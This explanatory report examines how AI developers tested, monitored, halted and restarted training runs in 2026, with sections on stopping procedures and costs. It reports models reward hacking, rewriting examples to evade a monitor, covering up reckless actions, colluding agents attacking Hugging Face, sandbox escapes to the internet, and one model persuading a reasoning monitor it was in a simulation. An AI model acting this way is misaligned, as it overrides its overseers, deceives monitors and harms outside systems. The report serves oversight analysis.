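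Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a tendency towards reward hacking, meaning that it found ways to earn rewards without doing the task, and that the company did not detect this until late in training. More frequent capability tests might not have helped, since they measure what a model can do when it tries. Anthropic needed to monitor how the model was earning its rewards, and the company has been building tools for that since Sonnet 3.7.

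Those tools began as a handful of classifiers and grew into an automated review of every training environment before and during a run. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested its monitoring on known examples of reward hacking. The monitoring caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. Mythos Preview then rewrote the examples to make them harder to spot, using up to 50 edits and seeing the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% fell below that level. Three days after publication, Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* to clarify that the test had covered one key component of the system, not all of it. Even so, the monitoring worked early enough to prompt a rollback during the Mythos run in February 2026. Anthropic could not have done this as early with Sonnet 3.7.

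Careful analysis can also take a long time. The *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's first attempt at a full risk report, assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It used evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finalized it 67 days later, on 26 October. No decision depended on the report, because Anthropic had already judged that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. At ninefold annual growth, though, that delay would have used up the whole margin in the first policy.

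### When the tests ran out

By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

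METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and recommended a larger sample and finer-grained answers. METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to surveys like this are hard to get. It also objected to the logic, because AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully replace any researcher.

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview in much the same way. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time. Follow-up discussions that tend to move answers in one direction are a reason for caution.

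The company placed the model below the threshold mainly because of the Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment, which was based on talking to staff and watching them work. The system card gives examples of the model's failures that informed this judgment. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments on unchanged code in search of a lucky measurement. In another, it gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that one quick test would have settled.

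Anthropic also introduced a trend measure, which combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score and compares the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one. Mythos Preview was above the trend. Anthropic attributed the jump to causes other than AI speeding up its research, but said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

None of this evidence would be easy to gather mid-run. Staff can't say whether a model could replace a colleague until they have worked with it for a while. Developers can calculate a trend measure from a checkpoint, but Anthropic admits that the measure is noisy and backward-looking.

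### Mythos Preview before its announcement

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely, to make sure the model would not damage internal systems. According to jc-aiwiki, people from several teams ran about 12 lightweight assessments in parallel. For instance, they checked for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests and tried to get the model to copy out its own weights. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on 24 February.

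The review did not reveal how the model would behave. In the weeks after Anthropic first decided to deploy it internally, early versions sometimes took reckless measures to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases appeared to cover them up. Anthropic later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it made that decision. Monitoring during training had detected some loosely similar reward hacking, but it wasn't clear how that would carry over to real use. Staff discovered the worst behavior while using the model in complex settings, not through the test suite.

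Anthropic then added training environments that penalized actions such as gaining extra access or destroying things to get around an obstacle. All of the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of Anthropic's most effective changes. So the unfinished model was less capable than the one Anthropic announced in April but more dangerous in this respect, and staff were already using it extensively. A company that tests only to predict how the finished model will behave would miss this danger.

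The system card says that its results come from the final snapshot unless otherwise noted. It does not give the date of each snapshot or say how much training separated the version in the 24-hour review from the one Anthropic released. Without those details, outsiders can't work out how far the model developed between rounds of tests.

### Whether the risk discussion was late

Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview's risks on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect the day staff received access, and contained two rules that might have required the company to publish sooner. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, examines both rules.

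The first rule applied when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Many partner companies had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The post argues that any use outside Anthropic should count as public, especially use by companies whose software much of the internet depends on, which would mean the analysis was weeks late.

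One commenter disagreed, arguing that a deployment is public only if members of the public get access. Mythos Preview was never available to them, so on this reading the rule did not apply and nothing was late. But Anthropic's own system card cites the rule in explaining why the company was publishing a risk discussion. The commenter thought somebody might have copied the passage from an earlier document, or drafted it when the company still planned a general release. Others were less patient, and one complained that Anthropic too often implies a commitment and then retreats to the literal wording.

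The second was the 30-day rule for internal models, which in version 3.0 covered models that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic missed the deadline only if it determined before 8 March that Mythos Preview was such a model. It called the risk of misaligned behavior "very low, but higher than for previous models", but did not say whether the increase was significant. The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6, which replied that there was a strong case that the rule applied. The author was less convinced and did not reach a conclusion.

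The complaint about partners is the stronger of the two. The system card treats a limited release as covered, and it is hard to see why 40 more organizations would make a deployment public when the first dozen had not. Still, the policy did not define "public", so a breach is arguable but not proven.

### Internal models and GPT-6 Astra

Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's latest Risk Report disclosed an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos. Anthropic did not intend to release the model, so a policy of testing only before release would not have required testing it.

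Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, gives some of the results. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's composite of benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equated to about a month of progress. If Anthropic had waited for the composite to jump before testing for automated research, it could have missed the larger gain in that ability. However, Mythos 5 oddly scored below Mythos Preview on the research measure, although Anthropic had called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had ever trained.

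According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making its internal research significantly faster but did not believe the pace had doubled. A doubling could have put a model over the company's threshold for automated research. The report covered the period up to 15 July and came out about a month later, so outsiders learn how close Anthropic is to that threshold only after a delay. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

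OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to the company's overview, staff could not use the model until it had passed a "blocking" alignment evaluation. OpenAI also encrypted the checkpoints and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. As described, these measures cover the period before release better than Anthropic's 24-hour review did in February. But the overview does not say which checkpoints were evaluated or when, or how long staff used Astra before the public could. It also reports no result for AI self-improvement, the category in OpenAI's framework that is relevant to autonomy.

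## What stopping and restarting a training run involves

If a test finds warning signs halfway through a run, the developer has to stop a job that occupies thousands of chips, ideally without losing months of work. Engineers have plenty of practice, because large runs frequently stop and restart for reasons unrelated to safety. A safety halt is harder mainly because the developer must guard what the run has already produced and accept the delay.

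### How often runs stop anyway

In pretraining, all the chips work on the same step and combine their results before starting the next one, so a single failed chip can stop the whole job. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or one every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven were planned, for example to update firmware or change the dataset. Most of the rest came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

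Restarts used to take more manual work. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 992 chips. At least 35 times in two months, staff paused the run, looked for faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint. They estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times.

Newer systems waste less time but still stop often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips that spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. Another job, on 1,000 chips, consisted of 28 separate runs in ten days. About 17% of the incidents on ByteDance's platform were restarts engineers chose to make, mostly to improve the code or try a new configuration. The longest uninterrupted session for TeleChat2, a Chinese model, lasted 12 days, according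 to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). If chips failed as often as they did for Llama 3, a cluster of 100,000 would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour.

Other stops come from the training itself, such as when there is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM. They recovered by returning to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipping the batch of data that had triggered it. Developers can now avoid some rollbacks. For example, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes skipping the affected update and retrying the same data later.

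Rollbacks are still common. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. While pretraining that model, the team restarted 40 times from a checkpoint earlier than the latest one. The largest rollback discarded 4,217 steps of a 450,000-step run, or slightly less than 1%.

### Stopping a run, step by step

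Engineers should first switch off the software that restarts the run automatically. The K2 Team's software can relaunch a job from its most recent valid checkpoint, and a separate monitor triggers rollbacks when the loss is abnormal. If staff shut down the machines but left such tools on, the tools might restart the run as they would after a chip failure.

Next, the run should finish its current step and save its state. The checkpoint must include the model's weights and the optimizer state, which is mostly running averages that the training algorithm uses to decide how far to move each weight. Wan and colleagues put the optimizer state at six times the size of the weights in memory. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, so its optimizer state would be about 4.5 terabytes.

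The checkpoint must also record the step number and the run's position in the data and the learning-rate schedule, so that the model neither repeats nor skips material. *Plumbline* (2026), a study of training errors, lists five cases in which faults in counters like these, or in one of the model's tables, kept a resumed run from matching its checkpoint. Such errors are easy to miss because the loss may keep falling as usual.

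If the run stops without saving, it loses everything since the last checkpoint, which could be half an hour of work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a feature that prevents this by saving progress before a job ends. Engineers also have to consider the electricity supply. Meta found that a data center's power use can change instantly by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips start or stop together, so operators of larger clusters may need to shut down the chips gradually.

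After stopping a run, the company must decide what else on the cluster may keep running. Stopping the main run doesn't stop other training runs that branched from it. For example, Meta made a model specialized for coding by branching off the main Llama 3 run and training the copy on another trillion tokens. Staff may also be testing checkpoints or using them for work. After its July 2026 security incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided separately when each workload could resume.

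Securing the weights starts with finding every copy. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, kept one from roughly every 5,000 steps for the long term, and automatically uploaded copies to Amazon's cloud storage. A company with a dangerous model would need to stop such uploads and restrict access to every copy. In 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default. A company that halts a run should also suspend the routine deletion of old checkpoints, since it may want to return to one.

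Deleting only the optimizer state would do little to protect against a thief with enough chips, who could continue the run from the weights alone. The K2 Team did this deliberately partway through pretraining. It discarded the optimizer state and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps, 0.4% of the 240,000 steps in that phase.

To resume, engineers assign machines, rebuild the software environment, reconnect the chips and load the checkpoint. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that loading hundreds of gigabytes per chip takes minutes. ByteDance's engineers sometimes go back several steps and replay them to check that the loss matches the earlier curve exactly. If everything matches, the run continues as though it had never stopped, so a suspension need not make the finished model worse.

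A rollback also requires choosing how far to go back. The K2 Team's run kept spiking near step 199,540 after restarting from a checkpoint about 40 steps earlier. Going back to step 196,000 got it past that point, but more spikes followed within a few hundred steps. The run restarted more than 40 times from one checkpoint before a rollback to an earlier one got it through. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) likewise found that skipping the batches that triggered a certain kind of spike only delayed the next one, and suggests that the instability was already in the weights and optimizer state.

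If developers restart a model from an earlier checkpoint and train it on the same material, it will probably learn the same dangerous behavior again. When Anthropic discarded three days of the Mythos Preview run because of reward hacking, it also changed the training environments.

### What a model loses by stopping early

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it quickly at the start of a run and lower it towards the end. A high rate speeds up learning but keeps the weights jumping around good values until a lower rate lets them settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is therefore usually worse than the final model from a run planned to be that length.

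For Llama 3, Meta lowered the learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, following a smooth curve planned over 1.2 million steps. The developers of *BLOOM* (2022), an open model, planned their schedule for 410 billion tokens in case they had enough computing time to train on that many. Training ended before the rate had finished falling, and they released the model anyway.

When training its largest model, the K2 Team held the learning rate at its peak until the end of pretraining and then averaged the last four checkpoints, which has a similar effect to lowering the rate. A developer using this method can stop the run at almost any point and get a reasonable model with little further training.

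This also has a drawback for a developer who halts a run because of a dangerous ability, since anyone who obtained the unfinished checkpoint could finish training it with little further compute. For example, K2-Horizon's largest model went through four more stages after pretraining, and the last three added only about 5% to the tokens it had seen. Over those three stages, its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 70.7% to 84.9%. The learning rate was already low by then, so much of the gain probably came from better data and longer texts.

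The company faces a similar problem if it wants to use the halted model itself. Lowering the learning rate properly requires more training, which a strict halt would forbid.

### Stopping part of an RL run

It is easier to stop part of an RL run than part of a pretraining run. Some machines run copies of the model on tasks, and others use the results to update the weights. The tasks come from many environments, such as a coding sandbox or a simulated customer. Engineers can stop drawing tasks from one environment while the others continue, though they also need to shut down any programs the model has left running there.

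Automatic restarts need different settings in reinforcement learning (RL) post-training than in pretraining. A chip may sit idle while the model waits for a tool, and *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that a fault detector designed for pretraining could treat this as a failure and restart the job endlessly.

The K2 Team started from one checkpoint and trained five expert models separately, for areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, then merged their weights in a few minutes. With this method, a developer worried about one expert could stop training it and leave it out of the merged model.

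Removing environments is a good response when those environments are faulty or insecure. When Anthropic reviewed its production environments in spring 2026, it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed. Removal is much less effective at limiting a general ability such as hacking, because the model may still improve at it by practicing ordinary programming, and it keeps whatever it learned before the environments were removed.

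### What a two-week stop costs

Consider a run on 100,000 chips, the size of a cluster that xAI had built by 2025. On 28 November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip at $9.52 an hour. Two weeks is 336 hours, so the chip time is worth:

100,000 × 336 × $9.52 ≈ $320 million

The total depends heavily on the rental price. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $5.45 an hour for a group of recent chips that includes the B200, which would lower the total to $183 million. The total would be $92 million with older H100 chips at $2.74 an hour, the October transaction price in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026). A company that owns its chips or has a long contract probably pays less than any of these prices suggest.

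Stopping is cheap by comparison. Losing half an hour of work since the last checkpoint would waste about $480,000 of chip time at the highest of those prices.

During the two weeks, the company could use the chips to serve customers, test the halted model or train smaller ones. It could probably also rent them to other companies, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes rental capacity as very scarce. If 80% of the chips went to equally valuable work, the hardware cost would fall from $320 million to $64 million. It would fall less if a security flaw in the cluster caused the halt, because many other jobs would have to stop too.

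Giving the chips other work doesn't recover the lost time. The model still arrives two weeks late, and so does any research that depends on it. If competitors continue and their effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, it rises by about 9% in those two weeks. If they all stop for the same period, the company doesn't fall behind them, but its hardware cost is the same.

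### Five kinds of pause

Companies and journalists use the word "pause" for several different actions, which leave different things behind.

| Action | What the developer does | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not starting a run | Postpones training | Earlier models and the plans for the new run |
| Suspending a run | Saves its state and stops | A checkpoint with all the abilities gained so far |
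| Rolling a run back | Returns to an earlier checkpoint | The earlier checkpoint, plus any later copies that nobody has deleted |
| Removing some environments | Continues RL without certain tasks | A model that keeps what it learned from them and is still improving |
| Finishing but not using the model | Completes training and locks the model away | A complete model with all its abilities |

A developer can avoid having a new model to guard only by not starting the training run. But it has to base that decision on forecasts and earlier models, because there is no new model to test. A developer that finishes a model and then locks it away has not halted development.

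One announcement can cover several of these actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned RL runs were still on hold while smaller training continued. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) also used "pause", for a stop of several weeks in Anthropic's higher-risk RL environments.

A company that halts a run could delete every checkpoint so that it doesn't have to guard the model. Anthropic's first policy included this option for a model that had passed the next safety level. Deleting the checkpoints halfway through a 100-day run on 100,000 B200 chips would destroy about $1.1 billion worth of computing at the November price. Suspending the run preserves that investment, but the company must protect the weights for as long as it keeps them.

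## The halts of 2026

Between February and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI suspended training runs, discarded part of one, postponed a very large one and removed tasks from others. Nearly everything known about these halts comes from the two companies' own posts, which explain the reasons in some detail but give few exact dates.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February, during Mythos Preview's RL run, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun to address one on tasks where there was none. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training to return to a checkpoint from before the model had picked up these habits, then changed the environments and resumed the run.

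This is about as easy as a halt gets, because the bad behavior was visible in the model's ordinary output and only days old, and staff could trace at least part of it to particular tasks.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. It had also discovered that misconfigured software had trained models on their private reasoning in a fraction of runs. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt that software while the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the production mix, and those environments could return only after they were repaired and reviewed again.

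The freeze covered changes to environments, and Anthropic does not report stopping any run because of it. A security drive that began the same month may have slowed development more. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

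A later experiment by Anthropic suggests that the bad environments justified this effort. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attack other systems. None of the public models Anthropic tested in the same simulations behaved as badly. However, a model trained entirely on faulty environments is an extreme case, so the experiment is better evidence of the kind of harm these environments can cause than of how much they had already caused.

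### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI began testing its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, the company launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that was unusually persistent. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so the test would show what they could do.

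OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but many received tasks that were impossible by mistake, started looking for ways to cheat, and discovered one another through an internal store of software packages. METR (2026), which investigated with Redwood, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune reported that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

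OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and stopped the tests. The next day, it connected them with the attack. It already had monitoring tools that could have detected what the agents intended. According to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that the company had underestimated the system and had not applied those tools to this evaluation.

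The damage happened during a dangerous-capability test, not during training. OpenAI extended the halt to training because RL runs also let models execute code and use tools in its research clusters. After stopping the riskiest work there, the company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. This pause began in late July, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026).

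OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them as an intruder would, and extend its monitoring to more runs. Smaller-scale training then continued under stricter controls. The company's posts don't mention a pause in pretraining, a stage in which the model takes no actions. They also don't describe a test that the environments had to pass before the halt could end.

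In July OpenAI also described pausing the internal use of a model that could work towards a goal for a very long time. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. The company built new safeguards during the pause. This was not a development halt, because staff stopped using the model but training did not stop.

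### Astra and the largest RL run

The second reason for slowing down came from a capability test. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgment. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

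OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It also delayed Astra's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on one of its models because of its hacking ability.

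Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still paused. Workloads that met the new requirements could continue, and safety and alignment research got priority in the more secure environments. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to study how the model behaved, check that the safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment. Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at the company, told reporters that things were still far from normal.

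OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for it. The company does not say when the hold began. If it began with the pause in late July, it lasted about a month. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, when it formally designated Astra as Critical.

The evidence for that designation was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra again did much better than Sol. Experts also watched it find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

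OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not given a total. The only figure it gave is for monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored (running the model, as opposed to updating its weights). This figure varies a lot between workloads. If inference accounts for half the computing in an RL run, monitoring adds about 10% to the run's total.

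Monitoring requires extra computing indefinitely, unlike a one-time pause. At an overhead of 20%, ten weeks of monitored inference need an extra two weeks' worth of computing. Within a few months, OpenAI could therefore give up as much computing to monitoring as it did to the two-week pause, although monitoring doesn't delay research in the same way.

### Anthropic's summer pause

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in its records. On 30 July it reported that it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. An outside company had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, from its testing of Claude Mythos 5.

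Anthropic then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal tests. It also stopped training unreleased models in its riskier RL environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect models trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It designed the version used in training so that models would not learn to evade it. By 31 August, most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were waiting for human review, and others for a better version of the classifier.

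The press often described these halts more broadly than the companies did. In Nolan's headline for Fortune, Anthropic was pausing "some AI training", which is accurate but omits that the pause applied to certain environments. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, went further, reporting that Anthropic had suspended non-essential training. It also presented the reassignment of 150 engineers as a response to the summer's incidents, although it had begun months earlier. 杨 reported that OpenAI had paused Astra's training for more than two weeks, while OpenAI wrote only of "certain training for Astra". Someone who read only the headlines would think that both companies had stopped developing their best models, but neither had.

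Anthropic was not very forthcoming about its own pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks in the past month. Some of them were probably still paused when it made the earlier statement.

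A later investigation gave some reason to doubt the monitoring on which the restart depended. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed, and said it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts. It also found that its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught this sort of behavior. But its new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5 argued so persistently that it was in a simulation that the monitor reached the same conclusion.

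Newer models did better but were still not safe. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that the setting was simulated, which was true, so the 30% rate may not carry over to real systems.

### OpenAI's second pause

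On 20 September, three weeks after OpenAI restarted its large RL run, an agent training on a separate search task got onto the internet. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search, but the agent found a gap in the network's filters and sent questions to a public chatbot through it.

The monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and according to 千龙网 the alert reached human reviewers three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's August rule allowed.

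OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It announced the wider pause on 25 September. Public products such as ChatGPT continued as usual. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model "could not access the live internet". Because that assumption had failed, the safety case no longer justified letting similar runs continue.

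This time OpenAI stated its conditions for restarting beforehand. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found several previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI disclosed three weeks later. The wider pause therefore lasted between six and eleven days, depending on how soon after the escape it began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company now bars all internet access when training frontier models.

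OpenAI abandoned the run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment training, even though the old run's rewards already penalized escapes of this kind. How much work it gave up is unknown, but abandoning a run is a stronger response than rolling one back three days, as Anthropic did in February.

OpenAI also worked on stopping faster. In November, it said it could cut off a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop matters more, because the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in September the delay was in hours.

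### What set the halts off

No company has attributed any of these halts to a test triggered by effective compute growing by a set factor. This is weak evidence about how well such tests work, because hardly any companies were committed to running them. OpenAI had dropped its twofold testing interval in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its fourfold interval on 24 February 2026. Only the February rollback could have happened while an interval was in force, and the model's behavior in training prompted it.

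It is more useful to ask whether a scheduled capability test would have given the same warning.

| Halt | Where the warning came from | Would a scheduled capability test have given it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rollback, February | The model's output during training | Probably not, because the problem was a habit and not an ability |
| Anthropic's freeze, April | A backlog of unchecked environments | No |
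| OpenAI's two-week pause, July to August | An attack that agents carried out during a capability test | No, the test gave them the opportunity |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra, August | Evaluations and expert judgment | Yes, and an earlier test might have given it sooner |
| Anthropic's pause in RL environments, summer | Old test transcripts and a report from the UK institute | No, the incidents happened in tests that Anthropic runs regularly |
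| OpenAI's second pause, September | Live monitoring of an RL run | No, the gap was in the network |

In most of these cases, the companies responded to what a model did or to weaknesses in the systems around it. Capability tests are not designed to find either. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits, which do examine behavior, gave no warning of misalignment as severe as in its hacking incidents. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

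The incidents also show a risk of solving the interval problem simply by testing more often. Both companies ran their hacking tests with safeguards reduced, so each extra round gives a capable model more chances to do harm if the sandbox fails to contain it. A developer that tests at every doubling therefore needs secure test environments even more than one that tests at every fourfold increase.

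Astra is the case closest to what the frameworks were designed for. A capability test pointed to a threshold, and the company restricted development as a result. It also looks like a case of overshoot. When the results came in, OpenAI had to pause Astra work that did not meet the stricter requirements, so at least part of that work had been running with weaker protection. If Astra already had the abilities that OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, it had passed the threshold before any test revealed it. Outsiders cannot tell how long before, because OpenAI has not published when it had last tested Astra or how much the model's effective compute had grown since.

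OpenAI released its first model at the High level in cybersecurity in February, and six months later it could no longer rule out Critical. At the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's illustration, effective compute triples in six months. A developer testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute could therefore have gone from High to Critical without a scheduled test in between, while testing at every twofold increase would have required at least one. This estimate is rough, since the February model may have been well past the High threshold when it was released, and OpenAI also tests its models before each release.

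None of the halts began because a model had reached a threshold for automated AI research, the autonomy-relevant capability that both companies' frameworks now focus on. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without permission and escaped a sandbox, and evading control in this way is also autonomy-relevant. OpenAI learned from the attack itself that its models could do these things in combination.

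### Whether OpenAI kept to its stop clause

OpenAI's stop clause requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Yet some training on Astra continued throughout August.

On a literal reading, OpenAI did nothing wrong. The clause applies to a model that reaches the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. This reading is convenient for developers because it lets them continue for as long as it takes to confirm a result. Anthropic's 2024 policy, by contrast, treated a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was below it.

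OpenAI made little use of this latitude. It applied its strictest security requirements to Astra because the model might be Critical, and paused any work that didn't meet them. The work that continued was smaller in scale, but the clause has no exception for small runs, so it still matters whether that work was secure enough. A small run can still raise a model's abilities, and a model that can break out of its environment can do so as easily from a small run as from a large one.

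If the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI was free to continue work of any size that met them. By 18 August it had defined stronger requirements and begun to apply them, and it said that some Astra training already complied. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, because OpenAI has described its requirements in general terms and has not published the standard a Critical model must meet or the evidence that a particular run met it.

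The timing of the formal decision also made the clause easy to satisfy. OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company therefore never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, which is the only situation in which the clause requires a halt. The large RL run for future versions of Astra had restarted four days before the post.

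On balance, OpenAI seems to have kept to the wording, and before September it paused much more than the wording required. It is less clear whether it met the purpose. The escape on 20 September showed that its network controls still had a gap several weeks after it had tightened them. TechSpot describes the model involved only as an internal research model, so it may not have been as capable as Astra. But OpenAI took the gap seriously enough to stop work on all its most capable models.

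### Ad hoc decisions and the companies' answer

Most of these halts can fairly be called ad hoc. No published rule required Anthropic to go back three days, or OpenAI to stop RL for two weeks after an attack. The companies decided what to stop once they knew what had gone wrong, and each pause lasted about as long as the repairs took. Deciding this way lets companies deal with problems that nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't know whether a company will stop next time, or show that it should have stopped when it didn't.

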